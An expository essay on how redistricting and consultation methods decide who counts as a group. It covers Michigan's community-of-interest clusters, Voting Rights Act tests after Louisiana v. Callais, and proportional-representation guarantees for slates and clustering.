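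The cluster called Upper Mitten, in the north of the Lower Peninsula, had 71 submissions. The algorithm put 51 in a group about recreation, the environment and agriculture, and 20 in a group about shared values and identity, including religion. The two groups cover almost the same area, so a purely geographical method would not have separated them.

The lab decided which clusters to split based on their size, not on how much their members disagreed. It split all seven clusters with at least 50 submissions and none of the others. The East Detroit and Grosse Pointe cluster had 42 submissions, so the lab did not split it, even though residents disagreed about whether the two places belonged in one district. The cluster's summary covered that disagreement in one sentence.

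### Eighteen days between versions

The first version of MGGG Redistricting Lab and OPEN-Maps Coalition's *COI Clusters for Michigan* (2021) is dated 26 August, and the second is dated 13 September. In between, the lab added the maps that arrived in August and ran the clustering again. It kept the number of clusters at 36, then merged two pairs of small neighbouring clusters, which left 34. The number of submissions listed under the clusters rose from 640 to 1,026.

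| Cluster | Submissions, 26 August | Submissions, 13 September |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Border Counties | 12 | 36 |
| Rural Calhoun-Jackson Counties | No separate cluster | 117 |
| Northwest Detroit and Palmer Park | No separate cluster | 7 |
| Hamtramck and waterfront communities | 14 | No separate cluster |
| Pontiac area | 9 | No separate cluster |

The first version described Hamtramck, a small city surrounded by Detroit, and the nearby waterfront as multi-ethnic, with worries about industrial waste and gentrification. In the second version, those worries appear in the summary for East Detroit and Grosse Pointe, though Hamtramck's residents hadn't changed their minds. Because the number of clusters was fixed at 36, each extra cluster in one part of the state left one fewer for the rest, so many late maps from one area could make a distant community lose its separate entry. The two reports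 don't show whether that happened to Hamtramck.

The largest wave of submissions came from Calhoun and Jackson counties, in the south. The lab suspected a coordinated campaign, because well over a hundred people had drawn nearly the same area and described it in very similar words, and the area closely matched the district of a sitting congressman. Such a campaign would be hard to reconcile with the amendment's exclusion of ties to incumbents. Chambers and colleagues note that coordination alone doesn't make a submission invalid, and are glad that their method doesn't give such a campaign 150 times the weight of spontaneous testimony. It doesn't, but these submissions still produced the largest cluster in the report, which the lab then split into three.

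### What became of the clusters

The lab has proposed a score for how well a set of districts respects the clusters. A small cluster earns a point if at least a chosen share of its population, say 80%, lives in one district. A cluster too large for that earns a fraction of a point, equal to the number of districts that lie mostly inside it divided by the number that could fit. No cluster can earn more than one point, whether 7 maps support it or 117. Merging two communities therefore halves their maximum combined score. If the scorer counts sub-clusters separately, the southern campaign could earn three points.

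Moon Duchin, the lab's director, was an expert witness in a Wisconsin redistricting case, where she used this score to compare three congressional plans with 36 clusters of Wisconsin maps. The plan from the group she was testifying for generally did best. She showed the results for every possible threshold, so she could not tilt the comparison by picking a favorable one, but the number of clusters was still a choice.

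Michigan's commission adopted no such rule, so its clusters never became constituencies. The 2024 evaluation found "limited evidence" that commissioners used them. This finding is more believable because both of its authors had a stake in the process. Voters Not Politicians had campaigned for the amendment, and the lab had made the clusters. Commissioners mostly reviewed maps one at a time. They began on 20 August, before the first report had arrived, and couldn't agree on how to interpret three maps of the Lansing school districts. They were soon reading the rest on their own time. The lab had $49,500 for the website, training and reports, while the consultants who drew the lines had more than $1 million and used different software.

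The evaluation gives one exception, Commissioner Anthony Eid, who cited clusters when he explained the districts in his congressional map. Their influence is easiest to look for along the southern border, where the cluster's submissions described a rural identity, farming, shared health care and trade across the borders with Ohio and Indiana. In the lawsuit over the final congressional map, Eid said that the commission had drawn the 5th District to take in the whole southern border. The cluster may have influenced that choice, but individual maps could have led the commission to the same district.

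The plaintiffs in that case argued in *Plaintiffs Response to the Commissioner Defendants Opposition* (2022) that the commission's use of "communities of interest" was nebulous. Their argument had merit, but the court did not rule on it. In March 2022 it held in *Banerian v. Benson* that federal courts can't decide such a claim, for many of the reasons that keep them out of partisan gerrymandering disputes. According to Loyola Law School's case summary, *Banerian v. Benson*, the plaintiffs also failed to get an injunction on their other claim, about unequal populations. A community the commission had ignored could therefore expect no help from a federal court on this criterion.

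Palmer Park, in Detroit, shows that recognition did not guarantee a community would be kept together. The organisation LGBT Detroit mapped it as a low-income, queer community of colour with about 90,000 residents. The map drew 98 comments, mostly supportive and far more than any other submission. The second report gave the area a cluster, and the commission discussed it, but the final congressional plan split it. The community was small enough to fit in one district, since a later opinion in *Banerian v. Benson* puts the ideal district population at 775,179. The clusters also didn't reflect the strength of its support, because they counted maps rather than comments. The 98 comments on one map added nothing to Palmer Park's seven submissions, while the southern campaign's separate maps each added one to its count.

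### Who drew no map

Chambers and colleagues point out that open invitations tend to attract people who are well-off and well organised. *An Analysis of Public Input on Michigan's Redistricting Process* (Kalasho, 2024) uses University of Michigan students' coding of 5,521 of the roughly 30,000 comments the commission received. One person spoke more than 130 times. East Central Michigan has 10% of the state's population but accounted for 16% of the references to particular regions. Northern Michigan, the Upper Peninsula and the Detroit area had fewer references than their populations would suggest.

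These figures are only a rough guide to the clusters. The students assigned regions by what a comment was about, not by where its author lived, and they left out maps attached to the comments. Some comments were mass emails about hiring staff.

Voters Not Politicians and other groups held hundreds of events to widen participation, and the Michigan Nonprofit Association offered materials in languages including Arabic and Bangla. But a large number of maps doesn't guarantee useful detail. Several people drew all of Detroit and some of its surroundings as one community, which helped to produce a cluster that covered half the state's population but was based on fewer than 20 submissions. The rules allowed this, but the commission learned little from it about which Detroit neighbourhoods belonged together.

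Some groups can't draw a useful map because their members live too far apart. The Nonprofit Association worked with a disability organisation to make its materials accessible, so the members of C in the invented town could have taken part, but they would have had no area to paint unless they lived near one another. Better outreach wouldn't change this, because districts can protect only communities that live close together.

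### Detroit and *Agee v. Benson*

On 13 September 2021, the date on the lab's second report, the commission was drawing Senate districts around Detroit. Commissioner Douglas Clark reminded his colleagues that some Detroit residents didn't want to share a district with Grosse Pointe, a wealthy, mostly white city next door, because they feared its money would give it most of the influence. Commissioner Rebecca Szetela answered that she had to balance their wishes against the Voting Rights Act, a federal law that protects minorities' votes from being diluted.

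Kethledge (2023) takes this exchange from some 10,000 pages of transcripts in his opinion in *Agee v. Benson*, a suit by nineteen Black residents of Detroit over the state legislative maps. He found that the commission's lawyers had told it to keep the Black share of each district's voting-age population at about 35–45%, a target with no support in the Supreme Court's rulings on the Voting Rights Act. The target came from an analysis of general elections, although the Democratic primary usually decides who wins in Detroit.

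The draft of 13 September had a Senate district in which 76.56% of voting-age residents were Black. That evening, the commission's general counsel wrote that she and a colleague were alarmed by such "packed" districts. In the final maps, all but one of the challenged districts fell within the target range, in a city that is almost 80% Black. The court held that the commission had sorted voters mainly by race, in violation of the Equal Protection Clause. A later opinion, *Agee v. Benson* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2024), gives the number of affected districts as seven in the House and six in the Senate. The commission redrew both maps, and the court approved the last of them in July 2024.

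The clustering doesn't appear to be responsible for the lines. Kethledge attributes them to the racial targets, and the evaluation found little sign that commissioners used the clusters. In Detroit, commissioners gave more weight to a racial target supplied by lawyers than to residents' accounts of their own communities.

The clusters might not have helped those residents much anyway. The lab had grouped East Detroit with Grosse Pointe because people's maps of them were close or overlapped. A commissioner who looked only at a cluster's outline would have seen a reason to join the two areas, though some residents wanted them kept apart. The evaluation recommends that the next commission decide early whether a request to keep two areas apart counts as testimony about a community of interest. It also suggests having trained interviewers help people draw their maps.

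### Missouri's maps and the price of privacy

If a commission does follow public maps, organised groups have a reason to submit large numbers of them. *Redistricting from the Bottom Up* (McWhorter, Hammond and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence based on *differential privacy*, which normally adds randomness to published statistics so that nobody can learn much about any one person in the data. Here the randomness limits how much any one testimony can affect the districts.

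They used 808 submissions from Missouri, which the same lab had sorted into 35 clusters, and had a computer draw large numbers of possible congressional plans at random. Plans that kept more communities together were more likely to be drawn, and a number called ε sets how much more likely. Changing one testimony can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus an allowance for error, so a lower ε means stronger privacy. When the method scores plans by the share of testimonies they keep whole, keeping one more whole makes a plan 1.65 times as likely as an otherwise equally good plan if ε is 1, but only 1.05 times as likely if ε is 0.1.

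With strong privacy, the plans looked much like those drawn without any testimony. Even without testimony, compact districts kept about 62% of the mapped communities whole, as many as the plan Missouri enacted in 2025. But testifying does almost nothing to help a community that compact districts tend to split.

Weaker privacy helps most communities but harms others. At an ε of 1, 16.1% of testimonies were split more often than if the computer had ignored all testimony. The share of plans that split the worst-affected testimony rose from 15.7% to 85.1%, because splitting it made it easier to keep others whole. When the method scored clusters instead, the smallest and least dense cluster fared worst, while those around St. Louis fared better. Very small areas were safe because the computer never divides a block group.

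The formal protection is also weaker than it looks. The estimated allowance for error is about 0.15 even at an ε of 0.1, so the probability of an outcome could shift by 15 percentage points or more. For cluster scores, the allowance exceeds 1 once ε passes about 3, and the guarantee then no longer limits the shift at all. Coordination weakens the protection further, because the limit on the factor by which a probability can change rises to e^(9ε) when nine people act together. For a campaign the size of the one in southern Michigan, even an ε of 0.1 would allow a factor of about 120,000.

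McWhorter and colleagues also replaced the nine testimonies in one cluster with nine fake ones from elsewhere. At low ε, the fakes had little effect in practice. Nine sincere testimonies from a small town would have had just as little effect, because the method limits everyone's influence whether or not they are telling the truth.

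## The Voting Rights Act: how courts decide whether a minority is a group

Federal courts would not have helped a Michigan community of interest that the commission ignored, but they do hear claims from racial minorities. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids electoral maps that give a racial or language minority less opportunity than other voters to elect representatives of its choice. A map can do this by *cracking* the minority (spreading its voters over several districts) or *packing* it (concentrating them in one). Since 1986 judges have used a three-part test to decide whether a minority is enough of a group to bring such a claim. In April 2026 the Supreme Court changed the test, and many minorities that used to pass will now fail.

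### The three preconditions

The test comes from *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), a case about legislative districts in North Carolina. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) restates the test before revising it. Under *Gingles*, plaintiffs first had to show that the minority was large and geographically compact enough to be a majority in a reasonably configured district. They also had to show that the minority was politically cohesive, and that the white majority voted as a bloc and usually defeated the minority's preferred candidate. A judge then considered the "totality of circumstances", including the state's history of discrimination and how often minority candidates won office.

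Each precondition resembles something a clustering method measures:

| Precondition | What courts look at | Nearest equivalent in clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Size and compactness | Whether the minority could be more than half of one district | Minimum cluster size, with distance measured on the ground |
| Cohesion | How many of its members vote for the same candidates | Low dispersion within a cluster |
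| Opposition by a majority bloc | How the majority votes, and who wins | Separation between clusters |

The size threshold depends on the number of seats. Suppose the invented town had a racial minority of ten people living on the same few streets. If the town elected five councillors from districts of 20 people, the minority could not be a majority in any district. If it elected ten from districts of ten people, six members of the minority would be enough for a majority. The number of seats affects which minorities can bring a claim, much as the minimum number of neighbours in DBSCAN affects which groups count as clusters.

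The third precondition depends on election results as well as on differences of opinion. In a district that is 40% Black, suppose 90% of Black voters support a candidate. If 20% of white voters do too, the candidate gets 48% and loses. If 25% do, the candidate gets 51% and wins, so white voters no longer defeat the minority's choice. The two groups are almost as far apart as before, and a clustering measure such as the silhouette score would hardly change.

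The biggest difference is that judges start with a minority that Congress has named and test whether its members vote as a group, whereas a clustering algorithm starts with the votes and produces unnamed groups. Section 2 therefore doesn't protect C, however united its members are, because wheelchair users are not a racial or language minority. But a mapmaker can't eliminate a racial minority as a group by choosing a different k, as an analyst can with C.

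Starting from a named race risks assuming that its members think alike, which the Supreme Court has called racial stereotyping. The cohesion test partly guards against this because plaintiffs have to prove how people voted. Lawyers can still argue about which elections to examine, and that choice matters in much the same way as the choice of statements on Polis.

### Estimating how each race voted

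Ballots are secret, so experts have to estimate voting by race from precinct results and the racial make-up of each precinct. The simplest method, which the expert in *Gingles* used, is *ecological regression*. It fits a straight line:

candidate's share = w + (b − w) × x

Here x is the Black share of a precinct's voters, and w and b are the shares of white and Black voters who support the candidate. Suppose the candidate gets 27% in precincts that are 10% Black and 76% in precincts that are 80% Black. The line through these points gives 20% support among white voters and 90% among Black voters.

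The method assumes that people of the same race vote alike wherever they live, apart from random variation. If white voters in mixed neighbourhoods are more likely to support the candidate than white voters elsewhere, the estimates will be wrong. Even without this assumption, a 76% result in the precinct that is 80% Black means that Black support there was between 70% and 95%. A later method, *ecological inference*, combines such ranges from many precincts with a statistical model. When the racial gap is as large as 70 points, these methods usually all show that voting is polarised. They are less reliable when the gap is small or the minority makes up a small part of every precinct.

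### *Petteway* and the merging of minorities

The test also requires courts to decide whether two minorities can count as one. In 2021 Galveston County, Texas, redrew the four precincts that elect its commissioners. It broke up the only one in which Black and Hispanic voters together formed a majority, though neither group was large enough to do so alone. A trial judge ruled that this violated Section 2. In *Petteway v. Galveston County* (2024), the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected that ruling by 12 votes to 6. It held that distinct minorities can't combine to bring a claim, overruling its 1988 precedent.

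Suppose a possible district has 28 Black, 30 Hispanic and 42 white voters, and 85% of each minority supports the same candidates. A method that merges people with similar votes would immediately put most of the Black and Hispanic voters in one group. Under the 1988 precedent, the two minorities could be tested as a single group of 58. After *Petteway*, a court in the Fifth Circuit has to test them separately, and each fails the size requirement before the court considers how its members vote.

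Judge Edith Jones, writing for the majority, relied on the wording of Section 2, which protects "a class of citizens" in the singular. If Congress had wanted to protect combinations of classes, she reasoned, it could have said so. The majority saw a coalition of minorities as a political alliance, and Section 2 protects voters from racial discrimination but not from losing elections. The majority also worried that plaintiffs could keep adding groups until they had a majority.

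Judge Dana Douglas argued in dissent that a class can include citizens of more than one race, and that the singular in federal statutes generally includes the plural. On her reading, nothing in the Act requires a court to treat Black and Hispanic voters as separate groups if officials exclude them together because neither group is white. The cohesion test would already stop plaintiffs from combining groups that vote differently.

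The dissent seems right that voting records are a better guide to cohesion than a rule against merging minorities. The official categories already merge groups that often vote differently, such as people of Cuban and Mexican descent, who are both counted as "Hispanic". But the majority's worry has some merit. Two minorities may both support the Democrat in November but prefer different candidates in the primary, and the larger one may then choose the representative for both. Evidence from primaries would help show whether that happens. The Supreme Court has since given primaries a much bigger role, for a different reason.

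### *Louisiana v. Callais*

About a third of Louisiana's people are Black. After the 2020 census, the state drew six congressional districts, one of them with a Black majority. A federal judge found that this probably violated Section 2, so the state drew a second majority-Black district, which stretched about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. The state chose that shape to protect three Republican members of Congress, including House Speaker Mike Johnson. Other voters then sued, claiming that the state had sorted people by race in violation of the Equal Protection Clause.

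On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court agreed with them, by six votes to three. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion accepts that complying with Section 2 can justify using race to draw a district. But it holds that Section 2, correctly read, had never required Louisiana's second district. The opinion keeps the three preconditions in name and changes what plaintiffs must prove at each stage:

- Plaintiffs usually submit illustrative maps to show that another majority-minority district is possible. They may no longer use race as a criterion in drawing them.
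- The maps must also meet all the state's legitimate aims as well as its own map does. These can include a target number of seats for one party or a margin of victory for an incumbent.
- To prove cohesion and bloc voting, plaintiffs must control for party, showing racial differences that party affiliation can't explain.
- In the totality of circumstances, judges must focus on present-day intentional discrimination and give much less weight to past discrimination and its lasting effects.

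The Louisiana plaintiffs failed at every stage. Their preferred map would have put Representative Julia Letlow, one of the three Republicans, in a district with more than twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans. They had shown that Black and white voters consistently supported different candidates, but they hadn't controlled for party.

### A group that disappears

A hypothetical district with 400 Black and 600 white voters shows how much the new requirement changes. Suppose a mapmaker who ignored race could still draw a compact Black-majority district nearby, so that only the other two preconditions are in doubt. Everyone votes in their own party's primary and for that party in November.

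| Election | Black voters | White voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General election, for the Democrat | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| Democratic primary, for candidate X | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Republican primary, for candidate Y | 50% | 52% | 2 points |

Under the old test, the general election is strong evidence for the plaintiffs. Black voters are cohesive, and the Democrat loses by 520 votes to 480 because four-fifths of white voters choose the Republican. If this happens regularly, the plaintiffs meet both preconditions.

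Controlling for party means comparing Black Democrats with white Democrats, and Black Republicans with white Republicans. In the general election, the racial gap within each party is zero, because everyone votes for their party's candidate. In the primaries it is five points or less, and Black and white Democrats prefer the same candidate. On this evidence, the 400 Black voters no longer count as a cohesive group facing a hostile bloc, even though their votes haven't changed.

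A clustering algorithm given only the November votes would also fail to identify Black voters as a group. It would divide the voters by party, into 480 Democrats, of whom 360 are Black, and 520 Republicans, of whom 40 are Black. Under the old test, a court could recognise a racial minority that the algorithm would split between two clusters. Under the new test, the court asks whether race explains any voting that party doesn't, which brings the law closer to the algorithm's result.

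The U.S. Supreme Court points to *Gingles* as an example of evidence that would still be enough. There, most white voters refused to support any Black candidate even in Democratic primaries, and those primaries effectively decided who took office. But that kind of evidence may not be enough in a district with two competitive parties. If 90% of Black Democrats in the invented district supported X and only 10% of white Democrats did, X would win the primary with 70% despite this racial split, because three-quarters of the primary's voters are Black. X would then lose in November to voters whose choice could be explained by party. It isn't clear how plaintiffs could show that a white bloc defeats X for reasons other than party.

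The data are also worse. Mississippi, Alabama and Georgia don't register voters by party, so experts would have to rely heavily on primaries, in which far fewer people vote.

### The majority's reasons and Kagan's reply

Alito begins with the words "less opportunity than other members of the electorate". A Republican in a mostly Democratic district has little chance of electing a Republican, and that isn't considered discrimination. On this reading, a voter's opportunity is whatever results from the state's permissible criteria for drawing districts, and minority voters are entitled to the same. He argues that because the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only purposeful discrimination, a law that enforces it should impose liability only when the evidence strongly suggests that the discrimination was purposeful.

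He also argues that conditions have changed since 1986. Black turnout exceeded white turnout in two of the last five presidential elections, and the South now has two strong parties whose support often follows race. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Court held that federal courts can't decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. The majority says that without a control for party, Democrats could present those partisan claims as claims about race. Computers also make it easy to find an alternative map that serves all the state's aims, if one exists.

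Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, would have gone further. He wrote that Section 2 doesn't apply to district lines at all, so no minority could use it to challenge a map.

Justice Elena Kagan's dissent, which Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, starts with an imaginary state. A circular district in the middle is 90% Black and votes Democratic, and the five districts around it are 90% white and vote Republican. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and puts one in each of six new, mostly white districts. If the districts have equal populations and the slices are equal, every new district is about 23% Black, and Black voters can't elect anyone they prefer.

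She argues that this was a textbook violation before *Callais*. Now the state can say it wanted six safe Republican seats. The plaintiffs' map would also have to provide six, which no map with a Black-majority district could do. She thinks even a racial split within one party would rarely be enough. If Black, Hispanic and white Democrats in Harlem preferred different candidates, the state could still defend lines that favoured one group by saying it wanted to protect an incumbent.

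Kagan objects that controlling for party removes the evidence plaintiffs need, because in most places racial differences in voting appear as differences in party choice. If Black voters become Democrats partly because of the parties' positions on race, then race affects their vote partly through party, and controlling for party hides that part of the effect. If they are Democrats for unrelated reasons, the control is more defensible. Precinct results can't show which explanation is right.

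The majority uses evidence about the state's motive to decide whether the minority is a group. Comparing voters within parties is a reasonable way to study motive, because a legislature that wants to weaken Democrats may crack Black neighbourhoods without caring about race, and the comparison can help show whether race or party better explains its choices. But cohesion concerns how voters behave, and the 360 Black Democrats in the invented district want the same candidate and lose together whatever the legislature intended.

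The two sides also disagree about whether plaintiffs now have to prove intent. In 1982 Congress rewrote Section 2 to cover discriminatory results, after the Court had required proof of intent, and Kagan says the majority has brought that requirement back. Alito denies this and says plaintiffs could still win if race-neutral criteria produced many maps with majority-minority districts and the state had no legitimate reason to reject them all. Some claims could succeed under that test, but a legislature can defeat most of them by announcing a partisan goal.

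Kagan also argues that the old test already adjusted to progress. As neighbourhoods integrate and voting becomes less polarised, minorities stop meeting the preconditions, and the number of successful suits had fallen in every decade since 1982. This seems a better way to phase out the law than deciding in advance that conditions have changed, because each case would depend on current local evidence.

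### Courts and elections since April

A county case in Mississippi gave an early indication of how the new test works at trial. DeSoto County, south of Memphis, is more than 30% Black, but ABC News' *Judge rules against effort to create majority-Black DeSoto County districts* (2026) reports that no Black person holds any of the 25 offices elected under its map. After a twelve-day trial with 36 witnesses, Judge Glen Davidson ruled for the county on 24 June (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, *Opinion*, 2026). Democracy Docket's *Court upholds map targeting Mississippi Black voters* reports that the plaintiffs failed at the *Gingles* stage, where courts must now ask whether party explains the voting.

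The county's lawyer, who also chairs the state Republican Party, said Democrats were angry because they couldn't win in a Republican county. The ACLU of Mississippi said courts were now being told to ignore the clear results of discriminatory maps. Both descriptions fit a place where race and party overlap. The county has a Black sheriff, elected countywide, which is some evidence that white voters don't always defeat Black candidates. But a candidate's race alone doesn't show whom Black voters preferred.

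Higher courts have also been undoing earlier victories. *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) describes how *Callais* wiped out a ruling that was supposed to lead to special elections for Mississippi's supreme court. *Citing Callais, appeals court overturns Black voters’ redistricting win in Georgia* (Rice, 2026) reports that an appeals court sent the Georgia case back in August for a new decision under the updated test. Another appeals court had vacated a victory for Native American voters in North Dakota in July. *With Voting Rights Act gutted, Supreme Court vacates discrimination finding* (Hutzler, 2026) reports that on 5 October the Supreme Court vacated a finding that Washington State had diluted Latino votes in the Yakima Valley. Rice and Hutzler both write for Democracy Docket, whose founder heads a law firm representing plaintiffs in Georgia.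 The Georgia and Washington orders don't settle whether those minorities meet the new test, but they require plaintiffs who had already won to argue their cases again.

Schoenherr (2026), in *WashU Expert*, reports that six Southern states redrew their congressional maps after the decision and eliminated majority-minority districts. The Supreme Court intervened again in Alabama on 2 June. *It's All Politics* (2026) argues that the Court violated its own earlier opinion in the same litigation and gave very little reasoning. Georgia's Republicans called a special session to redraw maps for 2028 but dropped the plan for the time being after protests.

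Republicans gained less from the new maps in November than they had hoped. Travis Crum, a law professor quoted by Schoenherr, says the effort failed in four of the six states, partly because Black turnout was "massive across the South". In Alabama, Democrat Shomari Figures won nearly 54% of the vote in a district that legislators had redrawn to favour Republicans, according to News From The States' *Trump’s gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats* (2026).

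These results don't show that minorities can do without Section 2. Democrats had an exceptionally good year nationally. *Four States May Redraw Their Congressional Maps After Midterm Blue Tsunami* (Stanton, 2026) reported 254 House seats for Democrats and 162 for Republicans, with 19 still undecided. A map that fails in such a year may work in an ordinary one. Crum says nobody can know whether the high turnout will last, and he expects the decision to matter more when every state redraws its districts after the 2030 census. Victories like Figures's could also make a future claim harder, because the third precondition requires plaintiffs to show that the majority usually defeats the minority's candidate.

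Stanton names Maryland, Mississippi, New York and Wisconsin as states that may draw new maps before 2028. On 3 December, ABC News' *After mid-decade redistricting backfires for Republicans, Democrats split on redrawing congressional maps* (2026) reported that Democratic leaders disagreed about whether to redraw maps mid-decade too. If they do, minorities in Democratic states may face the same defence, since a legislature can cite a Democratic goal as easily as a Republican one.

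## Proportional representation without a fixed list of groups

Courts and clustering algorithms both have to settle who counts as a group, but *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of collective decisions, offers an approach that needs no list of groups. It requires the outcome to give any set of people that is large enough and agrees enough its share. Such a *proportionality guarantee* covers every possible set of people, including sets nobody has noticed, and one person can belong to many of them. Pairwise calibrated rewards also don't require named groups, but a proportionality guarantee protects each qualifying group separately, not just on average.

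### A share of the slate

Suppose a consultation has to send the council a short list (a slate) of k statements, and each of the n participants approves some of the statements on offer. A group of n/k people is then large enough to deserve one of the k places. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) formalized this idea as *justified representation* in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*. Whenever at least n/k people all approve the same statement, at least one of them must approve something on the slate.

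With ten people and a slate of two, any five people who agree on a statement deserve a place. Suppose five people approve statements 1 and 2, and the other five approve only statement 3. Each statement has five approvals, so a simple count produces a three-way tie. If the tie-break picked statements 1 and 2, the five people who approve statement 3 would have nothing on the slate, which would violate justified representation. The slate has to include statement 3 and one of the others.

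The condition is weaker than it may sound, because it requires only that one member of the group approve something on the slate. If one of the five who like statement 3 also approves statement 1, a slate of statements 1 and 2 becomes acceptable. Aziz and colleagues considered stricter versions, but some sets of ballots make those impossible to satisfy.

A simple procedure always satisfies the basic condition. It picks the statement that the most people approve, sets aside everyone who approves it, and repeats this with the remaining people until it has picked k statements. Suppose n/k people who all approve some statement ended up with nothing they approve on the slate. Their statement was available at every step, so each of the k picks must have set aside at least n/k people. The procedure would then have set aside all n participants, including this group, which contradicts the assumption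 that they approve nothing on the slate.

Aziz and colleagues also examined *Proportional Approval Voting*, which the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed in the 19th century. It chooses the slate with the highest total score, where a person who approves j statements on the slate contributes

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/j.

Each additional statement a person likes therefore counts for less than the last. The table compares the two kinds of slate when some people support statements 1 and 2 and others support statement 3.

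| Slate | Five against five | Six against four | Seven against three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements 1 and 2 | 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 | 6 × 1.5 = 9 | 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 |
| Statements 1 and 3 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 7 + 3 = 10 |

A simple count of approvals would give both places to the larger side in the second and third cases. The harmonic score gives the smaller side a place when it has four people, although justified representation protects only groups of five. Aziz and colleagues note that their proofs also work with a lower threshold, the *Droop quota*, which requires slightly more than n/(k + 1) people, or four in this example.

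The fractions make the shares proportional. If 60 people like one set of statements and 40 like another, the larger group's sixth statement adds 60/6 = 10 to the score and the smaller group's fourth adds 40/4 = 10, so a slate of ten splits six to four.

*Extended justified representation* requires more for larger groups. If a group has at least ℓ × n/k members who all approve the same ℓ statements, at least one member must approve ℓ or more statements on the slate. Of the rules Aziz and colleagues compared, only Proportional Approval Voting satisfies this condition. Finding its best slate is computationally hard, but a faster version that improves a slate one swap at a time also satisfies the condition.

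### Representation when people see few statements

In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) apply this theory to Polis and object to its list of the most widely supported comments. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, the list contains only comments from the first set. Justified representation would require a list of three or more to include at least one comment that the 49% agree with. Polis also selects comments that distinguish its opinion groups, but Halpern and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee representation in any rigorous sense.

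The theory assumes that everyone has considered every statement, but the average participant in the Uber consultation voted on only about 5% of the statements. Suppose half the public approves only statement 1, and the other half approves only statements 2 and 3. A slate of two has to include statement 1 to represent both halves. But all three statements have 50% support, so the organiser can't tell which one has different supporters from the other two unless some people vote on at least two of them. If the organiser picks two at random, there is a one-in-three chance of leaving out statement 1.

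Larger slates can hide such patterns in larger combinations of statements. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for some slate sizes, if an organiser decides in advance which statements each person will see, the number of participants needed grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the number of statements then multiplies this minimum by 2,048.

They therefore let earlier votes determine what later participants see:

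1. Start with any slate of k statements.
2. Show each new participant the whole slate and some other statements.
3. Estimate how much each of the other statements would add to the average harmonic score per person.
4. Add the best one, remove the statement whose loss costs least, and repeat until no addition would raise the average by 1/k or more.

This works because, under the stopping rule, the procedure can't end while n/k people share an approved statement but have nothing on the slate. Adding that statement would give each of them one point and raise the average by at least 1/k. The finished slate also satisfies the extended condition and an average version of it. For example, if 4 × n/k people agree on at least three statements, they approve an average of at least three statements on the slate.

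The number of participants required is still a problem in theory. For a slate of 10 from 200 statements, with 20 votes per person, Halpern and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of about 600 billion participants for the full guarantee to hold with 95% certainty. If groups have to be twice as large to qualify, the bound falls to about 350 million. Both bounds cover the worst possible pattern of opinion, and real opinions require fewer participants.

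Halpern and colleagues tested this on 13 Polis datasets, with 87 to 1,000 simulated voters each casting 20 votes. They filled in missing votes with predictions so that they could simulate any question, a step that a live version wouldn't need. Their best procedure, which reuses old votes and shows promising statements more often, passed a sufficient test for the extended guarantee in 83% of cases. A simple approval count passed in 62%, even with access to every vote. A slate that fails the test isn't necessarily unfair, but the comparison suggests that asking better questions can matter more than collecting more votes.

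The difference was clearer in a dataset that combined votes from a general politics forum and a conservative forum on Reddit. When a simple count was used to select ten comments, about a quarter of voters approved at most one of them. With the harmonic score and full information, that share was below 10%. The procedure with 20 votes per person came close to that result, although it had 2,135 comments to choose from.

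Using this method on Polis would require control over which comments people see. The guarantee doesn't cover comments that arrive too late for enough people to vote on, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a deadline for submissions. Early votes affect which comments later participants see, and organisers would have to watch for people who vote early to manipulate that selection.

Grossi notes that almost all the work on choosing representative slates has been academic. Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, tested the approach in a randomised controlled trial with a nationally representative sample. The trial compared Polis's summary with one based on social choice theory and one based on abstract argumentation, which aims for perspectives that don't contradict themselves. Participants judged how well the summaries represented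 their concerns, and the social-choice summary consistently did better than Polis's.

This is good evidence that the approach can produce summaries in which people recognise their views. It is weaker evidence about minorities, because an average can rise while 10% of people still feel ignored. Venkat also concludes that the method needs more theoretical work before it is fully suited to real consultations.

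### Clusters that no large group would leave

A slate represents people without sorting them, but assigning people to discussion tables or training separate models for them requires groups. Researchers have adapted proportional representation to clustering using the *core*, a concept from economics. A clustering is in the core if no set of at least n/k people could all do better by forming their own cluster. If each cluster has a centre, such as a representative statement, these people may also choose the centre of their new cluster.

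Suppose ten people have to form two clusters, and their opinions lie on a single scale. Five are at 0, four are at 1 and one is at 100. K-means puts the person at 100 alone and the other nine together, because this gives the smallest total squared distance. This result is not in the core, because the five people at 0 are half of the participants and so deserve one of the two clusters, and each of them would be closer to the other members of their cluster if the five formed their own.

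Caragiannis, Micha and Shah (2024), in *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering*, study cases like this, in which people care only about who else is in their cluster. Their version of an algorithm called *Greedy Capture* works as follows:

1. Grow a ball around each person, all at the same speed.
2. As soon as a ball covers n/k people, rounded up, make them a cluster and remove them.
3. Repeat with the people who remain.
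4. When fewer than n/k are left, put them all in one cluster.

In the example, the five people at 0 form a cluster immediately, and the other five form the second. The guarantee protects the five at 0, but the four at 1 are somewhat worse off because they share a cluster with someone 99 points away. The result is still in the core, because the four are too few to deserve a cluster of their own and nobody at 0 would gain by joining them.

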